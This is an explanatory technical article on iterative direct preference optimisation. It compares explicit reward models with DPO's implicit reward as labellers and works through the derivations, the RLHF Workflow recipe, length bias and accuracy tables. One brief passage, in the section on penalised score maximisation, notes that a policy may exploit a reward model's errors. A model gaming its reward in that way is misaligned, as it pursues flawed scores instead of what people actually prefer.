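# Iterative DPO with an explicit reward model as the preference labeller

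## Preference data, reward models and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Developers use it after a model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers, to move its behaviour towards what people prefer. Iterative DPO repeats this training in rounds, each using new responses from the current model. Every round needs a labeller to decide which response in each new pair is better. The labeller can be a person, a separate model trained to score responses, a language model prompted to act as a judge, or the model being trained, using a score that DPO defines. The choice of labeller matters because DPO treats every label as correct.

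### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. When researchers treat the model being trained as a distribution over responses, they call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

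A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen, $y_w$ ("win"), and one rejected, $y_l$ ("lose"). Comparisons have a practical advantage over numerical scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

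To learn from comparisons one needs a rule that connects them to quality. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

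The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal reward each win half the time, a lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Raising both rewards by the same amount doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this.

Labellers often disagree, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to compare outputs for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. However, the Bradley–Terry model rules out circular preferences, where people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no single scale of rewards can produce them.

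### Training an explicit reward model

An explicit reward model is a separately trained model that estimates the hidden reward. Its maker starts from a language model, removes the final layer that turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and puts in its place a linear layer with a single output. The network reads the prompt and the response, and the new layer computes one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the trainable parameters. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model:

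$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The loss for a pair is 0.69 if both responses get the same score, 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 higher, and about 3.05 if it scores 3 lower, so the loss is largest for pairs ranked wrongly by a wide margin.

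Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs per ranking. The reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled these overlapping pairs into one dataset, but not when they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. The trained reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors left out of it 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other about 72% of the time, so a reward model that disagrees with more than a quarter of human labels may still predict them roughly as well as another person would.

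### Maximising the score under a penalty

In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next trains the policy to produce responses with high scores. Maximising the score alone goes wrong, because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. The standard objective therefore has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

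The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed model, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Lowering $\beta$ allows the policy to move further in pursuit of higher reward, while raising it keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model's scores are more reliable because it was trained on similar text.

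Developers usually optimise this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, report that PPO keeps four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward), while DPO keeps two.

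### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They derived this from the same penalised objective in a few lines of algebra.

Take any reward function $r$. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

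Now define a new distribution, which reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise for each prompt becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, for instance, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e$, about 2.7.

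Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Even a continuation of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, the setting of one of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, allows more than $10^{112}$ possibilities. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

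The reward is $\beta$ times a log probability ratio, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, an intractable term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so this term is the same in both rewards. It cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the rewards.

What remains is a probability for each human choice in terms of two language models. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown optimal one, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

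$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad \rho_l = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This is the reward-model loss with a log probability ratio in place of the score. Anyone copying it should check the minus sign in front and the logarithms in $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) omits both, and the appendix to the original DPO paper swaps the two responses when deriving the gradient. The main text of the DPO paper has the correct loss, which is the one above with $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ written out.

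A gradient step on the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy favours the rejected response more strongly, relative to the reference model. This weighting is sensible when the label is right, but if the label is wrong and the policy had the order right, it makes the step in the wrong direction larger.

In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Those experiments used fixed sets of preference pairs, which is now called offline DPO.

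### Every DPO model can score responses

The quantity inside the loss is a reward in its own right, called the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Anyone who has a DPO-trained model and its reference model can compute the implicit reward of any response, including text that neither model wrote. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has made response A 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model and response B half as probable. Their implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, so A is preferred, with an estimated probability of 59%. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every response scores zero. The score therefore reflects what preference training changed, and a high probability under the reference model does not raise it.

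Without the $\beta\log Z(x)$ term, implicit rewards are not directly comparable between prompts. This does not affect labelling, because a labeller only compares responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so in principle it can label preferences as well as a separate reward model can.

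The proof covers what an implicit reward can represent, not what a model learns from a limited set of pairs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that explicit and implicit reward models are very similar, since both can be trained from the same language model, on the same pairs, with the same loss. They differ in how they compute the score. The explicit reward model applies the added linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole prompt and response, while the implicit reward model adds up log probability ratios for the particular tokens in the response. The two models can therefore agree on the training pairs and still disagree on new ones.

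### Labelling accuracy and distribution shift

The natural test of a labeller is its accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the truly preferred response higher. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, so a labeller that orders 71 pairs out of 100 correctly and ties on 4 has an accuracy of 73%. Random guessing gives about 50%. "Truly preferred" usually means preferred by a human annotator or a strong language model, and errors in those judgements limit how high the measured accuracy can be.

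An accuracy figure also belongs to the data behind it. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a labeller was trained on and the data it must label, and Lin and colleagues separate two forms:

- **Prompt shift** is a change in the prompts. A reward model trained on questions about cooking has to compare answers to questions about tax.
- **Response shift** is a change in the responses while the prompts stay the same in kind. The questions are still about cooking, but the training answers were short paragraphs and the new ones are long, with headings and bullet points.

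An early experiment suggests that unfamiliar responses can reduce a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained on English summaries by translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. The order of these results is more informative than the size of the differences, because the study used one small reward model and machine translation is a crude stand-in for how training changes a policy. When they altered words at random, small changes to the responses reduced the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence, so a wide gap between two scores gives little assurance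 on unfamiliar text.

Iterative DPO exposes its labeller to shifts in both responses and prompts. Each round deliberately changes the policy's responses, which moves them away from those the labeller was trained on. Developers also tend to use new prompts in later rounds, often from different collections than the original preference data. In earlier work on RLHF, Ziegler and colleagues addressed the shift in responses by collecting human comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward model throughout training. For summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the starting model's outputs. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful tone, the fresh labels made no clear difference.

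Collecting new human labels in every round is slow and expensive, so there is interest in automatic labellers. The implicit reward requires no extra model, since DPO already keeps the policy and the reference model in memory. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a DPO policy could make good use of unlabelled prompts by labelling its own responses, but they left the question open. An explicit reward model needs separate training and additional memory, though it can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a policy of 175 billion. Lin and colleagues have since reported that implicit rewards generalise less well to unfamiliar data than explicit reward models do. The question for iterative DPO is whether the policy's implicit reward still labels well enough, or whether a separate reward model improves the results enough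 to justify the extra training and memory.

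## How the loop of sampling, labelling and retraining works

The labeller's only task in iterative DPO is to rank several responses to the same prompt. The rest of the loop runs the same way with any labeller. This let Lin and colleagues run the loop once with an explicit reward model and once with the implicit reward, keeping the other steps the same.

### The steps of one round

Before the first round the developer needs a starting policy $\pi_0$ (usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers), a trained reward model $r_\phi$ and a large collection of prompts. The prompts need no answers. Each round then has four steps:

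1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample $K$ responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. For each prompt, mark the response with the highest score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and discard the others.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss. The result becomes the current policy for the next round.

In the basic version the developer trains the reward model once, before the loop starts, and does not update it afterwards.

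The scores only determine which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, and do not appear in the DPO loss. A reward model that ranks the top and bottom responses correctly is therefore good enough, even if its scores are badly scaled. Labelling finishes before training begins, so the reward model takes up memory during step 2 but not during step 4, whereas PPO needs it throughout training.

The loop samples new responses in every round because training changes the policy so much that a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand covers little of what it writes. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement from Anthropic's early work on RLHF, where the average ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

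### One pair, labelled correctly and incorrectly

Suppose a prompt asks how to keep fresh basil, and the reward model scores four sampled responses, A to D, at 2.1, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. The preference pair has A as the chosen response and D as the rejected one. Their scores differ by 2.4, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer A with probability $\sigma(2.4) = 0.92$. The other five possible pairs have smaller gaps, with predicted probabilities between 0.67 and 0.85. If the scores are well calibrated, the reward model is less likely to have misordered A and D than any other pair.

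At the start of the first round both log ratios are zero, so the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose training then raises the log ratio of A to +2 and lowers that of D to −3. A is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and D is about one twentieth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin $m$ between their implicit rewards and the new loss are

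$$m = 0.1\times\big(2-(-3)\big) = 0.5, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$$

The gradient that pushes the two log ratios apart has magnitude $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. It has fallen from an initial 0.050 to 0.038 because the policy already ranks the pair in the labelled order.

Suppose the reward model was wrong and people would prefer D. The first training step is as large as it would be with the correct label, but in the opposite direction. Training on the pair makes the worse response 7.4 times as probable and cuts the probability of the better one to a twentieth of its earlier value, yet the loss still falls from 0.693 to 0.474. A falling DPO loss is therefore no evidence that the labels are right, since it measures only agreement with them.

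A reversed label does more damage once the policy has learned the right order from similar pairs. At a margin of 0.5 in favour of the better response, the reversed label gives a loss of 0.974 and a push of 0.062, compared with a push of 0.038 from a correct label. At a margin of $m$, the push from a wrong label is $e^{m}$ times as strong as that from a correct one, which is 1.65 times at a margin of 0.5 and 7.4 times at a margin of 2.

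### The RLHF Workflow recipe

*RLHF Workflow*, by researchers at Salesforce and the University of Illinois, describes the loop in full, with public data and code. Earlier projects at Anthropic and Meta had shown gains from collecting new preferences during training, but they used PPO and didn't release all of their data. Dong and colleagues wanted a method that groups without paid annotators could reproduce, so they trained a reward model to label the preferences instead.

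| Part of the recipe | Setting |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on public instruction data |
| Reward model | Llama 3 8B Instruct with a single-score output, trained for one pass |
| Rounds | 3 |
| Prompts per round | 20,000 |
| Sampling temperatures | 1.0 and 0.7 |
| Preference pair | Highest score against lowest score |
| Reference model | The starting policy, in every round |
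| $\beta$ | 0.1 |

The reward model was trained on about 850,000 preference pairs from ten public datasets. People labelled roughly a third of these pairs, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 labelled the rest. The reward model therefore largely reproduces the judgements of an LLM judge, but it takes little compute to query hundreds of thousands of times.

The paper gives two figures for the number of responses per prompt. It describes each pair as the best and worst of 8 responses when explaining the sampling strategy, but gives 20,000 × 16 responses per round when describing data generation. Both figures would fit if the policy generated 8 responses at each of two temperatures, but the formal algorithm splits a single total between the temperatures, so a total of 8 would mean 4 at each. The example commands in *Online RLHF*, the code guide published with the paper, don't resolve this because they use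 4 responses at a single temperature. The best-supported reading is that each pair comes from a pool of 8, but compute estimates should allow for 16 responses per prompt, which would mean generating 960,000 responses over the three rounds instead of 480,000.

Sampling at two temperatures makes the pool of responses more varied. At temperature 1.0 the model samples each token with the probability it assigns to it, and at 0.7 it favours the more likely tokens. This variety is a practical substitute for the exploration in the theory behind the recipe, where one policy makes the best use of existing data and a second explores responses about which the data leave most uncertainty. Nobody has an exact formula for that uncertainty outside simple linear models, so Dong and colleagues instead drew both responses in a pair from the current policy and made them as different as possible by taking the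 best and worst of the pool. They also dropped pairs of identical responses.

A drawback of choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses is that a response can rank first because the reward model overrates it, not because it is good. A larger pool of responses gives more chances for this to happen.

The prompts came from six public collections, five of which also supplied training data for the reward model. Three rounds of training change the responses considerably, but most of the prompts resemble those in the reward model's training data. The recipe is therefore an easy test of how well an explicit reward model handles prompt shift. Lin and colleagues ran a harder test, because they took their prompts from *RLHF Workflow* but trained both labellers on a single dataset, UltraFeedback.

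The reward model learns from old preference pairs and then labels new responses, so no new human judgement enters the loop. Dong and colleagues conjecture that this helps because a model that judges responses usually generalises better than one that writes them. If so, the reward model can extend the preferences in the old data to responses not in that data. They did not test this directly. Their trained policy did better on chat benchmarks than one trained with offline DPO, but the two runs also used different prompts and responses.

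### Scoring responses singly or in pairs

An explicit reward model scores one response at a time. The alternative, a pairwise preference model, takes the prompt and two responses together and estimates the probability that the first is better. Dong and colleagues trained one as an ordinary language model that learns to output the letter of the better response, A or B. If the model assigns these letters probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the estimated preference for A is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. They randomised the order of the responses in training because such a model may favour a response for its position.

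Pairwise models can be more accurate than scalar reward models. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained both kinds from the same starting model on the same pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of labelled comparisons. With Llama 3 8B as the starting model, the pairwise model was right on 94.8% of reasoning questions and the scalar model on 87.8%. With the smaller Gemma 2B, the figures were 80.7% and 74.2%. Differences on chat and safety questions were under two percentage points. The researchers had tuned the training settings mainly for the scalar model, so the comparison probably doesn't favour the pairwise one. A pairwise model can also represent circular preferences.

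Dong and colleagues nevertheless labelled their pairs with the scalar model, partly because it takes less compute. Scoring 8 responses takes 8 passes through a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair appears in both orders to cancel position effects. With 16 responses, the numbers are 16, 120 and 240.

This objection is weaker than it looks from those numbers, because the loop needs only the best and the worst response. One can compare 8 responses in 4 pairs, then run one knockout tournament among the 4 winners to find the best and another among the 4 losers to find the worst. That takes 10 comparisons, or 22 for a pool of 16. The shortcut works only if the preferences are consistent, so that a response which beats B also beats everything B beats. A pairwise model's preferences are not guaranteed to be consistent, and where they are circular, the result depends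 on which responses are paired.

The other reasons were that the scalar model was about as accurate on tasks other than reasoning, and that a single score makes it easier to correct for length.

### Correcting for length

Reward models often give long responses higher scores, and the loop can amplify this bias. To measure the bias, Dong and colleagues took 2,000 prompts, sampled several responses to each from their starting policy, and computed the correlation between score and length within each prompt. The average correlation was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier public reward model, and 0.06 for their own.

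They attribute part of the difference to the training data. In most preference datasets, the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, they average 280 tokens, compared with 211 for the rejected ones. In three of the datasets that Dong and colleagues added, the chosen responses are shorter. This is clearest in their OpenOrca pairs, where chosen responses average 165 tokens and rejected ones 260.

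Even a correlation of 0.06 between score and length matters, because the loop pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 8 responses. If scores and lengths are both normally distributed, those two scores lie about 2.85 standard deviations apart on average. Multiplying that gap by the correlation gives the expected difference in length, which is 0.54 standard deviations for UltraRM-13B and 0.17 for the newer reward model. Across 60,000 pairs, the preferred response would therefore be slightly longer on average, and each round would again push the model towards longer text.

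Dong and colleagues found that their trained policy wrote much longer responses than the starting model, and they suspected the reward model was the cause. The group publishes its code under the name RLHFlow, and a later edition of its code guide, *Online RLHF* (2024), gives lengths for a second series of models. In that series, the average response to a standard set of test prompts grew from 1,175 tokens before the loop to 2,157 after three rounds. Some of that growth may be useful detail, so the figures alone don't show how much of it is bias.

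The simplest correction subtracts a penalty from the score before forming pairs:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the four responses about basil have 600, 300, 250 and 200 tokens and $\lambda = 0.004$ per token, their scores change from 2.1, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3 to −0.3, 0.0, −0.6 and −1.1. The second response is now chosen and the fourth is still rejected. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the first response earned its score with useful content, which the penalty doesn't measure. If $\lambda$ is too large, it replaces a preference for long answers with one for short answers.

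### What carries over between rounds

Dong and colleagues kept the starting policy $\pi_0$ as the reference model in all three rounds. The alternative is to make the latest policy the new reference at the start of each round. The formula for the optimal policy in the derivation of DPO shows how much this matters. With an ideal optimiser and an unchanging reward, the first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$. If $\pi_1$ then becomes the reference, the second round multiplies by the same factor again, and after $T$ rounds

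$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would therefore let the policy move as far as a single round at about $\beta = 0.033$. Real training stops well short of the ideal optimum, but updating the reference still lets the policy move further from its starting point for the same $\beta$. This helps if the reward model is still reliable there and hurts otherwise.

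The choice of reference also changes how much weight each pair gets. With a fixed reference, the policy has already moved away from the reference by round 2, so new pairs that it ranks differently from the labeller start with more weight. Updating the reference resets every margin to zero, so all pairs start with equal weight.

If the loop labels with the implicit reward, updating the reference model resets every implicit reward to zero, so the developer has to keep an older model to produce labels. An explicit reward model works whether or not the reference is updated.

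Each round can also reuse pairs from earlier rounds. Keeping them gives the policy more examples and some protection against forgetting, but they contain responses that the current policy may no longer write. In the formal algorithm of *RLHF Workflow*, each round trains on all the pairs collected so far. In practice, Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's weights instead of going back to $\pi_0$ and training on the whole history. They report that this halved the training time, and they saw no loss of quality.

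That saving suggests that each round trained only on its new pairs. Starting again from $\pi_0$ each round would mean training on 20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 in total. Continuing from the last model with only the new pairs would take 60,000, half as many, and the policy would still see every pair, oldest first. The example command in *Online RLHF* also trains on a single file of newly scored responses. "Retaining" earlier pairs can therefore mean either training on them again or only continuing from weights already trained on them, so a comparison of recipes needs to establish which is meant.

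### Hard labels or probabilities

The loop as described throws away the reward model's confidence. A pair with scores of 2.1 and −0.3 and a pair with scores of 2.1 and 2.0 get the same label, although the reward model gives only 52% to the first response in the second pair. One could use the predicted probability $p$ instead and weight both possible orders:

$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\,p\,\log\sigma(m) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

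This loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$. If $p$ comes from the reward model, that happens when the margin $m$ between the implicit rewards equals the gap between the explicit scores, which is 2.4 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. Training then has a definite stopping point. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however weak the original preference was.

The theoretical version of the algorithm in *RLHF Workflow* comes close to this. It draws each label at random with the probability that people would give it, and the average over many draws is the loss above. The practical version always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen. Since it takes the best and worst of a large pool, most of its pairs should have a wide score gap and a probability near 1, so this simplification does less harm than it would with randomly chosen pairs. Unlike hard labels, probabilities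 are useful only if the size of the gap between scores is meaningful. If the reward model confidently ranks a pair in the wrong order, a probability of 0.98 does almost as much harm as a hard label.

### Four early versions

The pieces of this loop came together over a few months in 2023 and early 2024. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, changed where the responses come from. DPO estimates an optimal policy, so the most suitable pairs would come from that policy, but nobody can sample from it before training has found it. Rejection sampling gets round this. One draws many candidates from the starting policy, scores them with a separate reward model, and keeps each candidate with probability

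$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates. The accepted responses approximately follow the optimal policy for that reward model, which then labels pairs of them. For the four basil responses and $\beta = 0.5$, the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.17, 0.03 and 0.01. At $\beta = 0.1$ the second response has a chance of about one in 8,000, and the method amounts to keeping the best response. The method needs only one round of policy training, since the sampling step does the work that later rounds would do.

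*Some Things Are More Cringe Than Others* (Xu et al., 2023) repeats the training with a different loss, the pairwise cringe loss. This loss raises the probability of the chosen response in the usual way. It lowers the probability of each token in the rejected response relative to an alternative drawn from the model's most likely predictions. A gate weakens the whole loss once the policy favours the chosen response by a sufficient margin. After each round, the policy generates new responses and a reward model labels them. DPO fits into the same loop, so the repeated labelling doesn't depend on a particular loss.

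Xiong and colleagues (2023) contributed exploration in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They framed the loop as a problem of choosing which responses to compare, using one policy that follows the current data and another that seeks informative alternatives. They proved guarantees for it under assumptions about the reward. Dong and colleagues took their framework from this paper. Xiong and colleagues restarted from the initial model in every round.

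Snorkel AI's version, by Tran, Glaze and Hancock, is the closest to the recipe that followed. It started from Mistral 7B Instruct and ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. The policy generated five responses to every prompt, PairRM ranked them, and DPO trained the policy with the highest-ranked response as preferred and the lowest-ranked as rejected. PairRM is a pairwise ranker with only 0.4 billion parameters, but according to Ye and colleagues, it performs about as well as a reward model built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

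All four are now mainly of historical interest. In the public code that grew out of this work, most of the differences between them are settings. RLHFlow's repository has separate scripts for generating responses, scoring them and training, and another script that runs them in a loop. The user can choose a scalar reward model, a pairwise model, or one that scores several qualities separately and combines them. The original code is written for a reward model that uses the same conversation format as the policy, so a user whose reward model uses another format has to convert the text first. Otherwise the reward model's input will be unfamiliar even before any real distribution shift has begun.

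RLHFlow last updated the repository in December 2024, so it serves better as a worked example than as maintained software. The DPO step is more standard. Dong and colleagues ran it with TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) still uses to teach DPO. The guide also covers computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance to save memory. In iterative DPO, a developer can do this once per round, as soon as the new pairs are ready, and then unload both the reference model and the reward model so that only the policy stays in memory during training.

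## Tests of labelling accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses

A fair way to compare two labellers is to train both on the same pairs and then test them on pairs from elsewhere. Lin and colleagues did this with three preference datasets and three starting models. For each combination, they trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy, then compared the reward model's scores with the policy's implicit rewards on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

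### Explicit and implicit rewards trained on the same pairs

The three training datasets differ in who judged the responses. HH-RLHF contains conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude, and a person chose the better reply in each. In Arena, visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena compared answers from two models. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 chose between answers from several language models. Each dataset also served as an unfamiliar test for the models trained on the other two. The remaining tests were Nectar (chat responses ranked by GPT-4), WebGPT (long answers to questions from Reddit, judged by people) and Summarisation (summaries of Reddit posts, also judged by people).

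The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The unfamiliar columns give the mean across the five other datasets, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Starting model | Training pairs | Familiar, explicit | Familiar, implicit | Unfamiliar, explicit | Unfamiliar, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 ± 0.2 | 59.2 ± 0.3 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 ± 0.4 | 59.7 ± 0.7 |
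| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 ± 3.1 | 64.3 ± 1.4 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 ± 0.5 | 66.3 ± 1.0 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 ± 0.4 | 67.7 ± 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 ± 0.3 | 62.6 ± 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 63.2 ± 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |

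On familiar pairs, the explicit reward model won 52% of the comparisons. On unfamiliar pairs, it won more than 90%, and its lead averaged about 3 percentage points and reached 7 at most. The lead for Gemma 7B trained on Arena is well within the variation between runs, but most of the other leads are not.

Choosing a labeller by its accuracy on a validation set from the training data can lead a developer to pick the one that generalises worse. With Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit reward model on familiar pairs but 2.0 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

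The explicit reward model also loses a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar data. Averaged over the nine rows, it falls from 76.6% to 66.3%, while the implicit reward falls from 76.7% to 63.5%, so most of the loss remains after switching to an explicit reward model. Some of the fall may come from harder test sets or noisier judgements rather than poor generalisation.

The choice of training data can matter more than the type of reward. When Lin and colleagues tested Gemma 2B on Arena, the explicit reward model scored 67.4% after training on HH-RLHF and 74.4% after training on UltraFeedback. The implicit reward trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.1%, higher than the explicit reward model trained on HH-RLHF.

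Model size matters too, because the implicit reward comes from the policy, which is often larger than the reward model. In the table, Gemma 7B's implicit reward beats Gemma 2B's explicit reward model by about 2 points on unfamiliar data, whichever dataset they trained on. These results don't support using a much smaller reward model to label for a larger policy, unless it has better training data. A reward model the size of the policy takes more compute to train. Training on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs took 12 GPU-hours at 2 billion parameters and 36 at 7 billion.

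### Cases where the implicit reward did better

The explicit reward model is more accurate on average, but not in every test. For Gemma 2B, Lin and colleagues report results for each of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, and the explicit reward model is more accurate in 11. After training on Arena, the implicit reward is more accurate on UltraFeedback (67.0% to 66.2%) and Nectar (68.8% to 67.8%). After training on HH-RLHF, it is more accurate on Summarisation (56.5% to 55.2%) and, by less than 0.1 percentage points, on WebGPT.

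With these exceptions, the explicit reward model wins 11 of 15 comparisons, or 73%, so the reported win rate of more than 90% probably counts each training run once, using its average over the five test sets. It shouldn't be read as a 90% chance that an explicit reward model will do better on any particular new dataset.

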